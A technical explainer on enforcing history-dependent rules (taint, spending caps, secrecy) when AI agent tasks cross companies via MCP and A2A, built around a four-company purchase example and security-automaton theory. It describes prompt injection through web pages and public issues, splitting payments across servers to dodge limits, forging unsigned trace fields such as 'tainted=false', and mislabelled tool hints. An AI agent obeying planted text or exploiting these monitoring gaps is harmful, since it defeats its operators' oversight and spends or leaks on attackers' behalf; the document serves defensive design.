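# Carrying Action History and Taint Across Organizations in Agent-to-Agent and Tool Protocols

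## Why a rule about past actions fails when a task changes hands

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by choosing actions one after another, such as reading a document, searching the web, sending a message or making a payment. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies that deploy agents limit what they may do. Many limits, such as a ban on single payments above 500 euros, can be checked by looking only at the requested action. Other rules are history-dependent, meaning that whether they allow an action depends on earlier actions in the same task. For example, the rule "no payment after the agent has read text from the open web, unless a person approves" allows an unapproved payment at nine o'clock but forbids an identical one at ten if the agent opened a web page in between.

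A rule about past actions is fairly easy to apply while one company's software handles the whole task. But agents also hand work to agents and services that other companies run. Two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), cover these handovers, but neither defines a shared record of earlier steps that the receiving company could check.

### What MCP and A2A are for

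MCP connects an agent to tools. A tool is a function with defined inputs and outputs, such as a calculator, a database query or a bank transfer, and a tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 to get rid of custom connectors. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting N AI applications to M tools used to take up to N × M connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of N + M implementations. A server may run on the user's own machine or on another company's platform. The monitoring service Sentry, for instance, hosts its own.

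An MCP call consists of a request with a tool name and arguments, and a reply with the result and an error flag. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, the client calls `get_weather` with the location "New York" and gets back a line of text with the temperature. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, every request contains all the information needed to process it, and servers infer nothing from previous requests. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, has to return a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. Even then, the server can keep track only of the calls it receives.

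A2A connects agents to each other. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organizations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The project froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

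An A2A exchange starts with the Agent Card, a public file in which an agent's operator describes its skills, its address and how to log in. The client agent then sends a message, often in ordinary language. The remote agent can answer at once or return a task, which has an identifier, a state such as "working" or "completed", and eventually an artifact, the product of the work. In the simplest example in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client asks about today's weather and receives a completed task with a short weather report attached. Whereas an MCP client chooses the exact function and its arguments, an A2A client states what it wants and the remote agent decides how to get it, possibly by calling a dozen tools or passing part of the job to another agent.

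The designers of A2A deliberately hid those decisions so that agents from competing vendors could cooperate without revealing their plans, memory or tools, a principle they call opaque execution. According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task identifier and the task's states. Lotfi and colleagues see this opacity as the main difference between A2A and MCP. They treat MCP servers as subordinate tool providers that the calling application fully controls, and A2A agents as independent peers that nobody outside can inspect. Their description of MCP fits a server on the user's own laptop much better than a payment server at another company, where the caller decides only when to call and the other company decides what the server does, remembers and logs. With either protocol, a handover can therefore put a task where the owner of a history-dependent rule has no control.

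### How one program keeps such a rule

The main reason to want rules that depend on an agent's past actions is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. *Information-flow control*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, describes an attack on coding assistants that researchers demonstrated in 2025. The attacker opens an issue, a public discussion thread on a software project, asking for information from a private repository. An agent then handles the issue for an employee who has access to both the project and the private repository, and it copies the private material into a public comment. The agent has legitimate reasons to read public issues, read private code and post comments. The harm comes from combining them, so a rule that judges each action alone can prevent it only by banning one of the three.

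This can also happen without an attacker. In another of Microsoft's cases, an agent working through a user's inbox reads a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales figures, then answers an email from a second colleague who is not yet supposed to know them.

A company could instead ask a person to approve every action. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but Microsoft's engineers object that requiring approval for every consequential action scales poorly and makes reviewers less vigilant. With a history-dependent rule, people review only the actions where something earlier in the task gives cause for concern.

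To apply the rule, software has to track what the task has accessed. A label is a machine-readable statement of how trusted or confidential a piece of data is. Taint is a mark showing that an untrusted or restricted source has influenced a piece of data or a task that read it. Once a task reads tainted data, the mark has to cover the whole task, because nobody can tell from outside the model which of its later choices that data influenced.

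The method in Microsoft's post has three steps:

1. Every piece of data that enters the agent gets a label.
2. Anything that the agent derives from labelled data inherits the most cautious combination of the labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document counts as untrusted.
3. Before each tool call, a separate program compares the labels with the policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

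The check in the last step does not rely on the judgement of the model, which is the part an attacker can persuade.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental version of this. The program keeps one label for the agent's whole context, updates it each time a tool returns a result, and checks its policies before making a call. This works because every tool result and every call passes through the program, so the label is current when the check runs. A counter kept in the program would enforce a spending limit just as well. The guarantee holds only for tools the policies cover, though, and the built-in policies so far apply to selected tools of GitHub's own MCP server.

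### One purchase, four companies

Suppose company A's purchasing agent needs spare parts. It hands the job over A2A to a sourcing agent at company B, which looks for sellers, compares their offers and pays by calling payment servers at companies C and D over MCP. This is an ordinary way to combine the two protocols. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP*, which explains how they fit together, describes a car repair shop where a mechanic agent operates its diagnostic scanner over MCP and asks a supplier's agent for a part over A2A.

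A has three rules for the task:

1. After the task has read outside text, no payment without a person's approval.
2. After the task has read A's price ceiling, meaning the most that A will pay, nothing goes to bidders except the order itself.
3. Payments in the task total at most 500 euros.

Rule (1) guards against prompt injection. Rule (2) exists because a seller who learns the ceiling will ask for exactly that much. Rule (3) limits the damage if everything else goes wrong.

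A hop is a handover of a task or call from one agent or server to the next. This task makes three hops: A to B, B to C, and B to D. It also involves four trust domains, each made up of the systems whose identities and keys one organization administers. A can decide which programs run in its own domain, which credentials they hold, and what they log, but it can only request these things in the other three.

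B's agent opens a web page about part prices. It then pays 300 euros through C and 300 euros through D. Leaving aside technical details such as the protocol version, the request that reaches C looks like this (the tool and the seller are invented):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Parts Direct", "amount": 300, "currency": "EUR" }
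  }
}
```

D receives the same request with its own seller in it. B is a customer in good standing at both companies, the credentials are valid, and the amount is modest, so both payments go through. But the task has now spent 600 euros, 100 more than rule (3) allows. It also made both payments without anyone's approval after reading a web page, which breaks rule (1) twice. The table lists the steps each company can observe.

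| Step | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hands the task to B | yes | yes | no | no |
| B reads a web page | no | yes | no | no |
| B pays 300 euros through C | no | yes | yes | no |
| B pays 300 euros through D | no | yes | no | yes |

Rule (2) holds in this run because B sent the bidders nothing it should have withheld, but it is no safer than the other rules. If B's agent had read the ceiling and then asked a seller for a discount, the seller would have received an ordinary question about price, with no sign that the agent had read secret information.

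Telling C and D about the limit is not enough on its own. If each of them refuses to let the task spend more than 500 euros, C permits 300, D permits 300, and the total is still 600. Two servers that each apply the limit separately can allow up to 1,000 euros in total, and n servers can allow n × 500. C would have to know how much D has already paid, and B's request does not include that amount.

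A could ask B, the only company with a "yes" in every row, to keep A's rules by writing them into the message that hands over the task. If B's operator merely passes that message to a language model, however, the rules end up in the same context as the web page, and planted text on the page can lead the model to break them. If B's operator has built a proper check outside the model, as Microsoft did for Copilot, the rules may well hold, but A cannot confirm this because A2A hides B's tool calls by design. A sees a finished task and an artifact whether or not B ran the check. Even if B is honest and has good software, it may lack part of the history. If A's own agent had read the web page before handing over the task, B would start with a clean record for a task that was already tainted.

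C is in a worse position than B because it does not know that A exists. According to Lotfi and colleagues, A2A authenticates each hop separately. A proves its identity to B, and B proves its own identity to C, but the protocol does not pass A's identity along. They rank this loss of identity over several hops among the two most severe of the eleven weaknesses they found in A2A 1.0, and they reported both to the project's maintainers. Their analysis assumes that every party follows the specification exactly and enables every optional safeguard, so stricter compliance would not remove the problem. They examined the text of the standard rather than running systems, and two companies that know each other can agree on extra checks. But C cannot ask what A's rules require until it learns that the task came from A.

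Something similar has already happened with stolen credentials. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes the case of Drift, a sales chat agent that hundreds of companies had connected to their customer records. Each had given it an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use an account on another service. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens and took data from more than 700 organizations. Each organization checked the tokens in isolation, and every check succeeded. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the victims, did not hear of the breach until the 23rd. Kolhe leads the AI agent business at Okta, which sells identity software, and his remedies lean towards such products, but that does not affect the dates. A faster warning would have helped against the Drift theft, but the purchase is a harder case because B's credentials are valid and there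 is nothing to revoke.

Kolhe adds that limits such as "read-only" or "at most two hops" rarely carry over from one trust domain to another. He gives no measurements, but the purchase shows how this happens. A's limits existed only in A's software, which was not handed over with the task.

### Three families of remedy

The first family attaches labels to data. Each label states how trusted and confidential an item is, and the receiver reads it before acting. Microsoft's prototype attaches such labels to MCP calls and results. The second family puts claims in tokens. The credential B uses to act on A's behalf would also contain A's limits and statements about earlier steps, in a form that C and D can verify. The third family relies on signed records and a later audit. Each company signs a record of what it did, and an auditor reconstructs the task from the records of A, B, C and D after both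 sellers have been paid.

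## What A2A and MCP messages carry and what they leave out

To apply A's rules, company C's payment server would need to know whether the task has read outside text and how much it has already spent. B's request for 300 euros contained neither fact, but the example showed only a tool name and arguments. Real messages have more fields, and some have names, such as "history" and "context", that suggest they might contain this information.

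A rule can rely on a field only if the field meets three conditions, and no standard field in A2A or MCP meets all of them. The protocol has to define the field, because receiving software usually ignores fields it does not recognize. The receiver needs proof, usually a digital signature, of who wrote the value and that nobody has changed it since. The value also has to reach the company that applies the rule, which in the purchase is two hops away from A.

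### The fields of A2A 1.0

The last three rows of the table are facts that a history-dependent rule would need and that A2A has no field for.

| Field | Does it exist? | Signed? | Does it survive a second hop? | Can a rule rely on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task id | yes | no | no, the next agent issues its own | only to find the task at the agent that issued the id |
| Context id, which groups the tasks of one conversation | yes, optional | no | no | no, a context has no owner |
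| Task history, a list of messages | yes, optional | no | no | no, the agent chooses what to keep |
| Caller's identity | yes, in the login data that travel next to the message | depends on the login method | no, each agent sees only its own caller | yes, for the immediate caller |
| Agent Card | yes | optional | no, each agent has its own | only for who published it, if the client verifies a signature |
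| Extension data | yes, optional | only if the extension adds a signature | only if every agent copies it | depends on the extension |
| Name of the requested operation | no | – | – | – |
| Identity of whoever started the task | no | – | – | – |
| Earlier actions, or taint | no | – | – | – |

Under the A2A specification, the agent that receives a new task generates its id, and the client cannot choose one. So the purchase has one id at B. If B passed part of the job to a fifth company's agent, that agent would issue another id, and no standard field would connect the two. Companies record the connection privately. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes a chain of two brokers, programs that pass tasks on to other agents. Each broker generates its own task id and context id. The first broker maps its ids to the second's, but the client never sees the second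 broker's ids, so it could not ask that broker about the task.

The history field contains the messages that the client and agent exchanged, but no record of what the agent did between them. The agent decides which messages to keep, and it may return fewer than the client asks for. B's visit to the web page would appear there only if B's agent mentioned it in a message and B's software kept that message.

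AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by a project that builds open identity software for agents, describes a less obvious omission. No field in an A2A message names the operation the client wants, so the remote agent has to work it out from the text. An Agent Card lists named skills and the permissions each requires, but a request never refers to them. An MCP request names the tool, such as `send_payment`, so a program that enforces rules can look it up. When A sends B the message "Please buy twelve brake pads", such a program has no name to look up and cannot know that a payment will follow.

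### Two missing fields in the A2ABreak study

In A2ABreak (September 2026), Lotfi and colleagues searched the A2A specification for omissions. Language models first broke the specification into 929 short statements, 283 of which described a change of state, such as a task going from "working" to "waiting for authorization". The team combined these 283 into a single model of the protocol. The raw version had 245 transitions, many of them duplicates, and the final one has 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model then searched it for sequences of permitted steps that break one of the specification's own security goals, and a second pass tried to refute each candidate.

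Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated second pass rejected one. Three of the people who built the tool reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the problem. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, which gives the reported precision of 73.3%.

The study also reports an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found, of 84.6%. This matches the reported precision only if that share is 100%. But the review covered only the tool's own candidates and had no separate list of A2A's flaws, so the study cannot show how many the tool missed. The two findings that matter most for action history are easier to trust than these figures, because each concerns a missing field, which anyone can check in the specification.

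A2A contexts have no owner. A context is a conversation that can span several tasks, and an agent may use the context id to look up what it remembers from earlier ones, such as a customer's preferences or approvals. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and the agent must check a caller's rights before showing or cancelling it, but a context has no creator field. A client may start a new task inside an existing context by sending the context's id, and the specification requires the agent to check only that this id matches the task id, if the message includes one. A client that knows another client's context id can therefore receive answers based on that conversation, or add text that the other client's later tasks will build on.

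The context id is the obvious place to attach action history, but history stored there can be applied to the wrong client or lost. Suppose B's software notes under A's context that a person at A has approved payments. A task that a stranger starts in the same context could inherit the approval. A client could also avoid a taint mark stored there by omitting the context id and starting a new context, and the mark could be lost if an agent lets the old context expire.

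Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent record which authenticated client created each context and allow only that client, and participants it has admitted, to use it. An operator can do this without waiting for the standard, because the agent keeps the owner's name in its own records. MuleSoft's broker, for instance, retains conversation history only if its login policy can establish a stable identity for the user. Interpretations differ on how much the standard already requires. AGNTCY reads the chapter on authorization as requiring checks on every A2A operation, whereas Lotfi and colleagues read it as requiring them only for operations on tasks. A company that depends on a partner's contexts should ask the partner which reading it follows.

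Second, identity is lost, so C has no information about A. According to Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the A2A project's guide for companies, A2A messages contain no user or client identity. That identity belongs in the HTTP layer, with the login data.

The loss does the most harm when an agent needs permission in the middle of a task, which A2A marks with the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Suppose B had handed the payments to another agent, E, and E needed approval. E would pause its task, B would pause its own, and A's agent would ask a person. By then no field would mention E. The request would seem to come from A's own agent, and the person couldn't tell who needs the permission or how many agents are in between. If the person gets a credential for E from a third service, that service isn't told about E either, and B could keep the credential when passing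 it on and reuse it.

Rule (1), which allows payment after outside text only with a person's approval, requires that C receive the answer to that question in a form it can check. A2A does not define such a form. AGNTCY cites a passage in the working draft that leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Under the same passage, agents must not treat the pause as permission, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the task. Even if A's manager approved the 300 euros, C would have only B's claim as evidence.

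Lotfi and colleagues propose that each task carry a signed token naming the originator and every agent that delegated it, either as a core field or as a standard extension. They suggest OAuth token exchange, an existing way to swap one credential for another that can name both parties. A request for permission would have to include the same delegation chain, and credentials would work only at the intended service and only for the agent that holds a particular key. For this finding and the one about contexts, the team wrote small formal models and had a program search them for violations. The program found a violation each time with A2A's existing protections, but none after the proposed fix was added.

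The fix would only partly help with the purchase. C would learn that the task came from A and could ask for A's rules, but a delegation chain lists who passed the task on, not what they read or paid.

A2A's Technical Steering Committee has replied to the team's report and is working with the team on changes to the specification. The team does not report which changes the committee accepts, and it has not yet tested whether the fixes would break software built on A2A's official development kits.

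### Card signatures and extensions

A2A defines one signature, on the Agent Card. It covers a normalized form of the card, so any later change to the content invalidates it. Signing is optional, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide to running A2A behind a gateway, says clients should verify any signature present. A verified signature lets A confirm who published B's card, but not whether B has the skills listed there, because B's operator writes those descriptions and nobody else vouches for them. The card also cannot record what happened during a task, because the operator publishes it before the task begins.

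Extensions are the official way to add what A2A lacks. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its card, each identified by a web address. The client uses a request header to ask for specific extensions and puts their data in the message's metadata.

One example extension in the A2A Protocol specification comes close to a record of provenance. A research agent returns a summary on climate change and attaches its sources, with the title, authors, access date and relevant passage for each. If B's agent attached a list like that to the finished order, A could see that the task had read a web page. However, the extension is only an illustration, and the list is unsigned. Because the agent writes the list, A would not notice if it left out a page.

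Support for any extension is also voluntary. If a client asks for one that the agent lacks, the agent should ignore the request and carry on. If A's agent had read untrusted text before the handover and sent B a warning in an extension that B does not support, the warning would be lost without an error. An agent can mark an extension as required, but that only lets it turn away clients that do not support the extension. To avoid losing the warning, A would have to read B's card first and find another supplier if the extension is missing. Even if B supports the extension, no rule in A2A requires B to pass the data on to C.

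A2A's guidance requires agents to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input, and it forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls. AGNTCY applies this to its own proposed extension, in which the client declares the operation it is requesting. The declaration may narrow what the client could already do but never widen it. Nobody has registered that extension yet, but the same principle applies to action history. C can act on an unproven claim that a task is tainted, since at worst it delays a legitimate payment. C should ignore an unproven claim that the task is clean, because accepting it would relax the rule.

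### The fields of MCP after the July 2026 revision

MCP changed more than A2A this year. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* compares the revision of 28 July 2026 with the one of November 2025 and lists the removal of sessions first.

| Field | Does it exist? | Signed? | Does it survive a second hop? | Can a rule rely on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name and arguments | yes | no | no, the next call has its own | yes, for the call at hand |
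| Session id | no longer | – | – | – |
| State handle, such as a basket number | if the server issues one | only if the server adds a signature | no, it means something only to that server | only for calls that use the same handle |
| Client name and version | yes, recommended | no | no | no, the client writes them itself |
| Trace keys | yes, optional | no | only if every program passes them on | for linking events, but not as proof |
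| Tool hints | yes, optional | no | no, they describe one server's tools | only if the caller already trusts the server |
| Earlier actions, or taint | no | – | – | – |

Under the old revision, a client first opened a session. The server could answer with a session id, which the client then had to include in every later request. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the new revision, explains that this made large deployments harder to run, because the operator had to either send all requests in a session to the same machine or give its machines a shared store of sessions. The new revision removes sessions, so any machine can answer any request.

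For a payment server, though, the session was the only grouping of calls that the protocol supplied. C could have limited the total paid in each session. The limit would have been weak, since B could open a second session and D would have kept a separate total, but it would have caught a client that paid twice in the same session. If B now pays twice through C, C receives two requests from one customer account, and the protocol doesn't indicate whether they belong to the same task.

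Handles, such as the basket number that a model passes back to a shop's server, replace the session. MCP's developers often find them more useful than sessions because the model can see a handle, reason about it and carry it from one step to the next. Leaving the handle to the model is a weakness when a rule depends on history. C could issue a handle per task, store the total spent under it and refuse any payment without one. The total would be accurate, but planted text could cause B's model to request a new handle with nothing spent on it. D could not tell what C's handle refers to.

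The revision also changes how a server asks for confirmation. C can respond to a payment request with a question, for example whether the user wants to pay 300 euros, and the client then repeats the request with the answer attached. C cannot tell whether a person or B's software answered, and the question reaches A only if B forwards it.

The client may also keep a short text for the server between the two requests and send it back with the answer. In the announcement's example about deleting three files, this text holds the step number and the file names in a simple encoding that anyone can read and rewrite. A server that stored a task's history there would need to sign it.

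In one respect, MCP messages provide more information for enforcing rules than A2A messages do. MCP requests over HTTP must repeat the tool name in a header, and the server rejects them if the header and body don't match. A gateway, a program that inspects each message between an agent and its tools and can block it, can therefore stop every call to `send_payment` without reading the rest of the request. The tool name is enough to ban payments or require approval for each one, but not to enforce a rule that depends on an earlier step.

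### Why a trace proves nothing

Tracing is a technique for following one request through many programs, mostly to find out where it was slow or failed. MCP's new revision fixes the names of three tracing keys, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, in a part of each message called `_meta`, so that software from different vendors can find them. With those keys, B's payment request could look like this (the values are invented):

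```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Parts Direct", "amount": 300, "currency": "EUR" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01",
      "baggage": "tainted=false"
    }
  }
}
```

The long string after the first hyphen in `traceparent` is the trace id, which every step in the same trace shares. The next string identifies the step that made this call. The `tracestate` key, absent here, holds extra data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` holds any name-value pairs the sender chooses.

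If B uses one trace id for its payments through C and D, anyone who can see both companies' logs can match the two entries and see that they total 600 euros. Trace ids are therefore useful in a later audit, but C has no reason to trust them when the request arrives, because the keys are unsigned. B can invent an id, copy one from an unrelated task or use a new one for each payment, and C cannot detect this.

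The `baggage` entry in the example is false, since B's agent had just read a web page, and writing `tainted=false` was as easy as writing the true value. Even an accurate trace may not be enough to answer C's question, because it connects the payment to an earlier step but need not record what that step read.

### Tool hints and who can trust them

Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each of its tools, and these are the closest thing in the protocol to a statement about risk.

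- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool's changes may delete or overwrite things. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call with the same arguments does no further harm. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. The default is true.

Under the worst-case defaults, a tool without hints counts as destructive and open to the outside world. According to Model Context Protocol's early 2026 review of the hints, many servers omit them and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

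Servers write the hints about their own tools, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. If a malicious server labels a tool as read-only, a client that believes the label may skip the confirmation step, and the tool can delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling them hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The hints are most useful where one company runs both the agents and the servers, since it knows who wrote them.

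If `openWorldHint` is trustworthy, B's software could use it in a history-dependent rule that treats the task as tainted once a tool with that hint returns a result, and then requires approval for payments. However, the hint describes the tool rather than each result, so a search tool has the same hint whether it returns a page from a government office or one from an attacker.

Hints also go in the wrong direction for C. A server sends them to its client to describe the server's tools, but C is the server and needs to know what its client has done.

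Five proposals for richer annotations in MCP were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI to label data by trust and sensitivity. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic planned to consider whether tool results should carry annotations too. The July revision of the protocol included none of the five proposals, and its list of changes contains no other field for provenance or taint.

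A2A is in much the same position. In late August, AGNTCY still listed credentials tied to a task id and a common meaning for approvals as things A2A had not standardized. Two companies that want to exchange history today have to agree on their own A2A extension or their own keys in MCP's `_meta`, and off-the-shelf software will not read either.

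## Choosing what the receiving organization must know

No standard field gives company C a record of what a task has already done, so A and B would have to send that information themselves. Most of B's work doesn't affect whether C may pay, so it is easier to send only the past facts that could change the result of a rule than to send a full account. For A's three rules, those facts fit on one line of text, however long the task has run.

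### Rules as security automata

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) asks which rules one program can enforce by watching another and stopping it just before it breaks them. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system work this way. Such a monitor has no information about future steps, so it can enforce only rules whose every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be remedied later. It can enforce "no payment after reading outside text" but not "every seller who takes payment must deliver", because a seller who hasn't delivered yet may still do so. Basin et al. (2012), who refined the theory, count history-based access rules among those that a monitor can enforce.

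Schneider writes such a rule as a security automaton, which has a set of states, a starting state, and transitions that each give the next state for one combination of current state and action. Before each step of the watched program, the monitor checks for a transition that matches the current state and the action. If it finds one, it allows the step and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise it refuses the step. Schneider's monitors then end the program, but *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes monitors that drop the forbidden action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. For an agent, the inserted action could be a request for approval.

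Schneider's first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The monitor does not have to store which file the program read, when, or how many others it read afterwards.

The state is all the information the monitor stores about past actions. Two histories that lead to the same state get the same answers from then on, so a monitor that takes over halfway through a task needs only the current state. If no two states of the automaton give the same answers for every possible sequence of later actions, the state is the least information about the history that is enough to decide the rule.

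Google researchers recently applied the idea to agents in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A language model turns the user's request into a rule before the agent reads anything from outside, and their engine compiles the rule into an automaton whose state can include values the agent has read. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must list the transactions first, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount from that list. A plain list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to any account.

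The team checked whether the rules would block each attack even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. They found that the rules would have blocked 93 to 95 percent of the attacks in the benchmark AgentDojo and 62 to 85 percent in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a list of permitted tools stopped about half as many. Like Microsoft's check for Copilot, this works only because the engine sees every call its agent makes, whereas C sees just one.

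### The state each purchase rule needs

Rule (1), on payments after outside text, looks like this as an automaton:

| Current state | Task reads outside text | Payment with approval | Payment without approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | becomes tainted | stays clean | stays clean |
| Tainted | stays tainted | stays tainted | no transition, so the monitor refuses |

The state is one bit. Schneider notes that a monitor can skip any action that leaves the state unchanged, so B would have to report only the first outside page its agent reads. The column for payments with approval contains no refusal, so C can apply rule (1) without any history if it holds a valid approval for this particular payment.

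Under rule (2), only the order may go to bidders once the task has read A's price ceiling. With a single secret, one bit would be enough here too. But real tasks read many confidential items, each with its own set of permitted readers, so the monitor needs a label. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent monitor whose label includes the set of parties who may still receive data from the task. Reading the ceiling reduces this set to A and B, and later reads can only reduce it further. A message to a bidder then has a transition only if it is the order.

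A wants sellers to learn nothing about the ceiling, and rule (2) only approximates this. Schneider explains why no monitor can enforce it exactly. Whether a message reveals the ceiling depends on what B would have written under a different ceiling, and a monitor observes only the actual run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter substitute, such as banning all messages except orders. But the exception for orders leaves a gap, since an order that offers exactly the ceiling reveals it. A could close most of the gap by requiring the order to repeat the seller's asking price.

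Rule (3) needs a running total. A payment has a transition only if it keeps the total at or below 500 euros, and the monitor refuses any other payment. Counted in cents, the total therefore has 50,001 possible values, which fit in 16 bits. Some other rules about sums need more and more storage as a task goes on, and Schneider gives an example.

Automata can also be combined into one that refuses an action whenever any of them would. Its state consists of their individual states, so a monitor for all three rules would still hold one bit, one label and one number after a thousand steps.

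Schneider adds that a component can enforce a rule alone if all the actions the rule's automaton reacts to arise in that component, in which case nobody else needs the history. In the purchase, that component is B, which could enforce all three rules if A trusted B's software and told B what A's own agent had read before the handover. Only B can realistically enforce rule (2), because no other company sees both the reading of the ceiling and the message to the bidder. For rules (1) and (3), C and D can refuse a payment even when B's software fails, provided the relevant history reaches them.

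### When the set of past events is enough

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) classifies rules by the information a monitor must keep to enforce them. Some rules need no memory, such as a ban on single payments above 500 euros. Others need the full sequence of events. Between these are rules that need only the shallow history, which is the set of events that have happened, without their order or number.

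Several well-known rules need only this set. Under the Chinese Wall rule, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. This would suit B, whose sourcing agent could learn A's price ceiling and then work for A's competitor. Under the low-water-mark rule from the 1970s, a program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to that file's level of trust and may no longer write to files above that level. Rule (1) does something similar with web pages and payments.

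Rules (1) and (2) also need only the set. Rule (3) does too, but only if every payment has its own number. Otherwise the event "paid 300 euros" occurs once in the set, whether B paid 300 euros once or twice. Fong points out that the result depends on how one describes events, because if each event includes its position in the sequence, the set contains as much information as the sequence.

A monitor that records which actions have occurred, but not their order, cannot enforce some rules. Fong proves this with a rule over four actions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. After the first two actions, the set is {*a*, *b*} in both cases, but the next permitted action is *c* in the first and *d* in the second. To accept both sequences, a monitor that has only the set must permit *c* and *d* in both cases, so it also accepts *abdc*, which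 the rule forbids.

The purchase would run into this if A made rule (1) slightly stricter, so that an approval counts only if the person gave it after the task last read outside text. The change is sensible because somebody who approved a payment at nine o'clock could not have considered a page that the agent read at ten. But the set {page read, payment approved} is the same in either order, so it is not enough to check the stricter rule. Fong also describes monitors that can forget, and such a monitor could enforce the rule by erasing the approval each time the task reads another page, but it would have to receive the events in order. If C learns of the approval from A and of the page from B, it must also know which came first, and the two companies' clocks may disagree.

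### Facts that one report can prove

Rules depend on four kinds of facts, which differ in how much the receiver must know before relying on them.

| What the rule depends on | Example | What the receiver needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something happened | a person approved this payment | one true report |
| Something never happened | the task has read no outside text | a complete record of what the task read |
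| How often, or how much | the task has spent at most 500 euros | a complete record of payments, including those in progress |
| In what order | the approval came after the last outside page | a complete record of both kinds of event, in an agreed order |

One true report is enough for the receiver to know that an event happened, but to conclude that an event never happened, the receiver must know that the record has no gaps. A thousand true reports about trusted documents do not show that the task never read a web page, because the report of that read could be missing. Signing each report doesn't help, because the signatures don't show whether other reports were never sent.

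Checking a limit on a total amount, like checking that something never happened, requires a complete history, because a missing payment makes the total look smaller than it is. Minimums are easier to check because a rule that requires two approvals needs only two true reports, even if a third is missing. Agents can also evade limits by splitting payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that checking each transaction separately misses spending broken into small or repeated payments.

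Kravchenko and colleagues build the difference into their rule language, where `prior` requires that an earlier event has happened and `no_prior` requires that it has not. A call that fails `prior` can succeed later, once the agent has, for instance, obtained a missing approval. A call that fails `no_prior` stays forbidden because the log only grows, unless someone with the authority to do so grants an exception. Their log counts a tool call only once the tool reports success, so it leaves out payments with unknown outcomes. That would be dangerous for a spending limit, and they leave running totals to a separate component.

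The two kinds of fact also differ in how long they stay true. Once a task has read outside text, that remains true for the rest of the task, so C can rely on an old report of it. A report that the task has read no outside text can become false a second after B sends it. A spending total that C received a minute ago is only a lower bound on what the task has spent.

Completeness is hard even within one company. Schneider observes that a rule against sending after reading works only if its author has found every way to send and every way to read, including those buried deep in the system. For rule (1), outside text can arrive in web pages, emails, tool results that quote either, or a message from another agent. In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent decoded an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent that ran separately. When the message went through the monitoring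 software, the software carried the taint along and blocked the second agent's critical call. If the first agent had paraphrased the instruction over a channel outside the software's control, the taint would have been lost. B's connections to other companies are likewise outside A's control.

### Splitting 500 euros or asking A

Rule (3) is the hardest for the payment servers to enforce, because if C and D each apply the limit separately, the total is not capped. Writing the limit into B's credential doesn't change that. *AIP* (2026), which proposes tokens that work over both MCP and A2A, includes a budget field, but it sets a ceiling for each token, and the software that verifies the token does not add up what the agent has spent.

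If C and D share no information, A can divide the limit in advance by giving B two allowances of 250 euros, one valid only at C and the other only at D. Each server keeps its own total, and the sum cannot exceed 500 whatever the servers do and in whatever order. But C must now refuse the first payment of 300 euros, although the task has spent nothing and rule (3) permits the payment. A has replaced its rule with a stricter one, which, as Schneider notes, never permits what the original forbids but may refuse what the original permits. The loss grows with the number of servers. Ten equal allowances would limit every payment to 50 euros.

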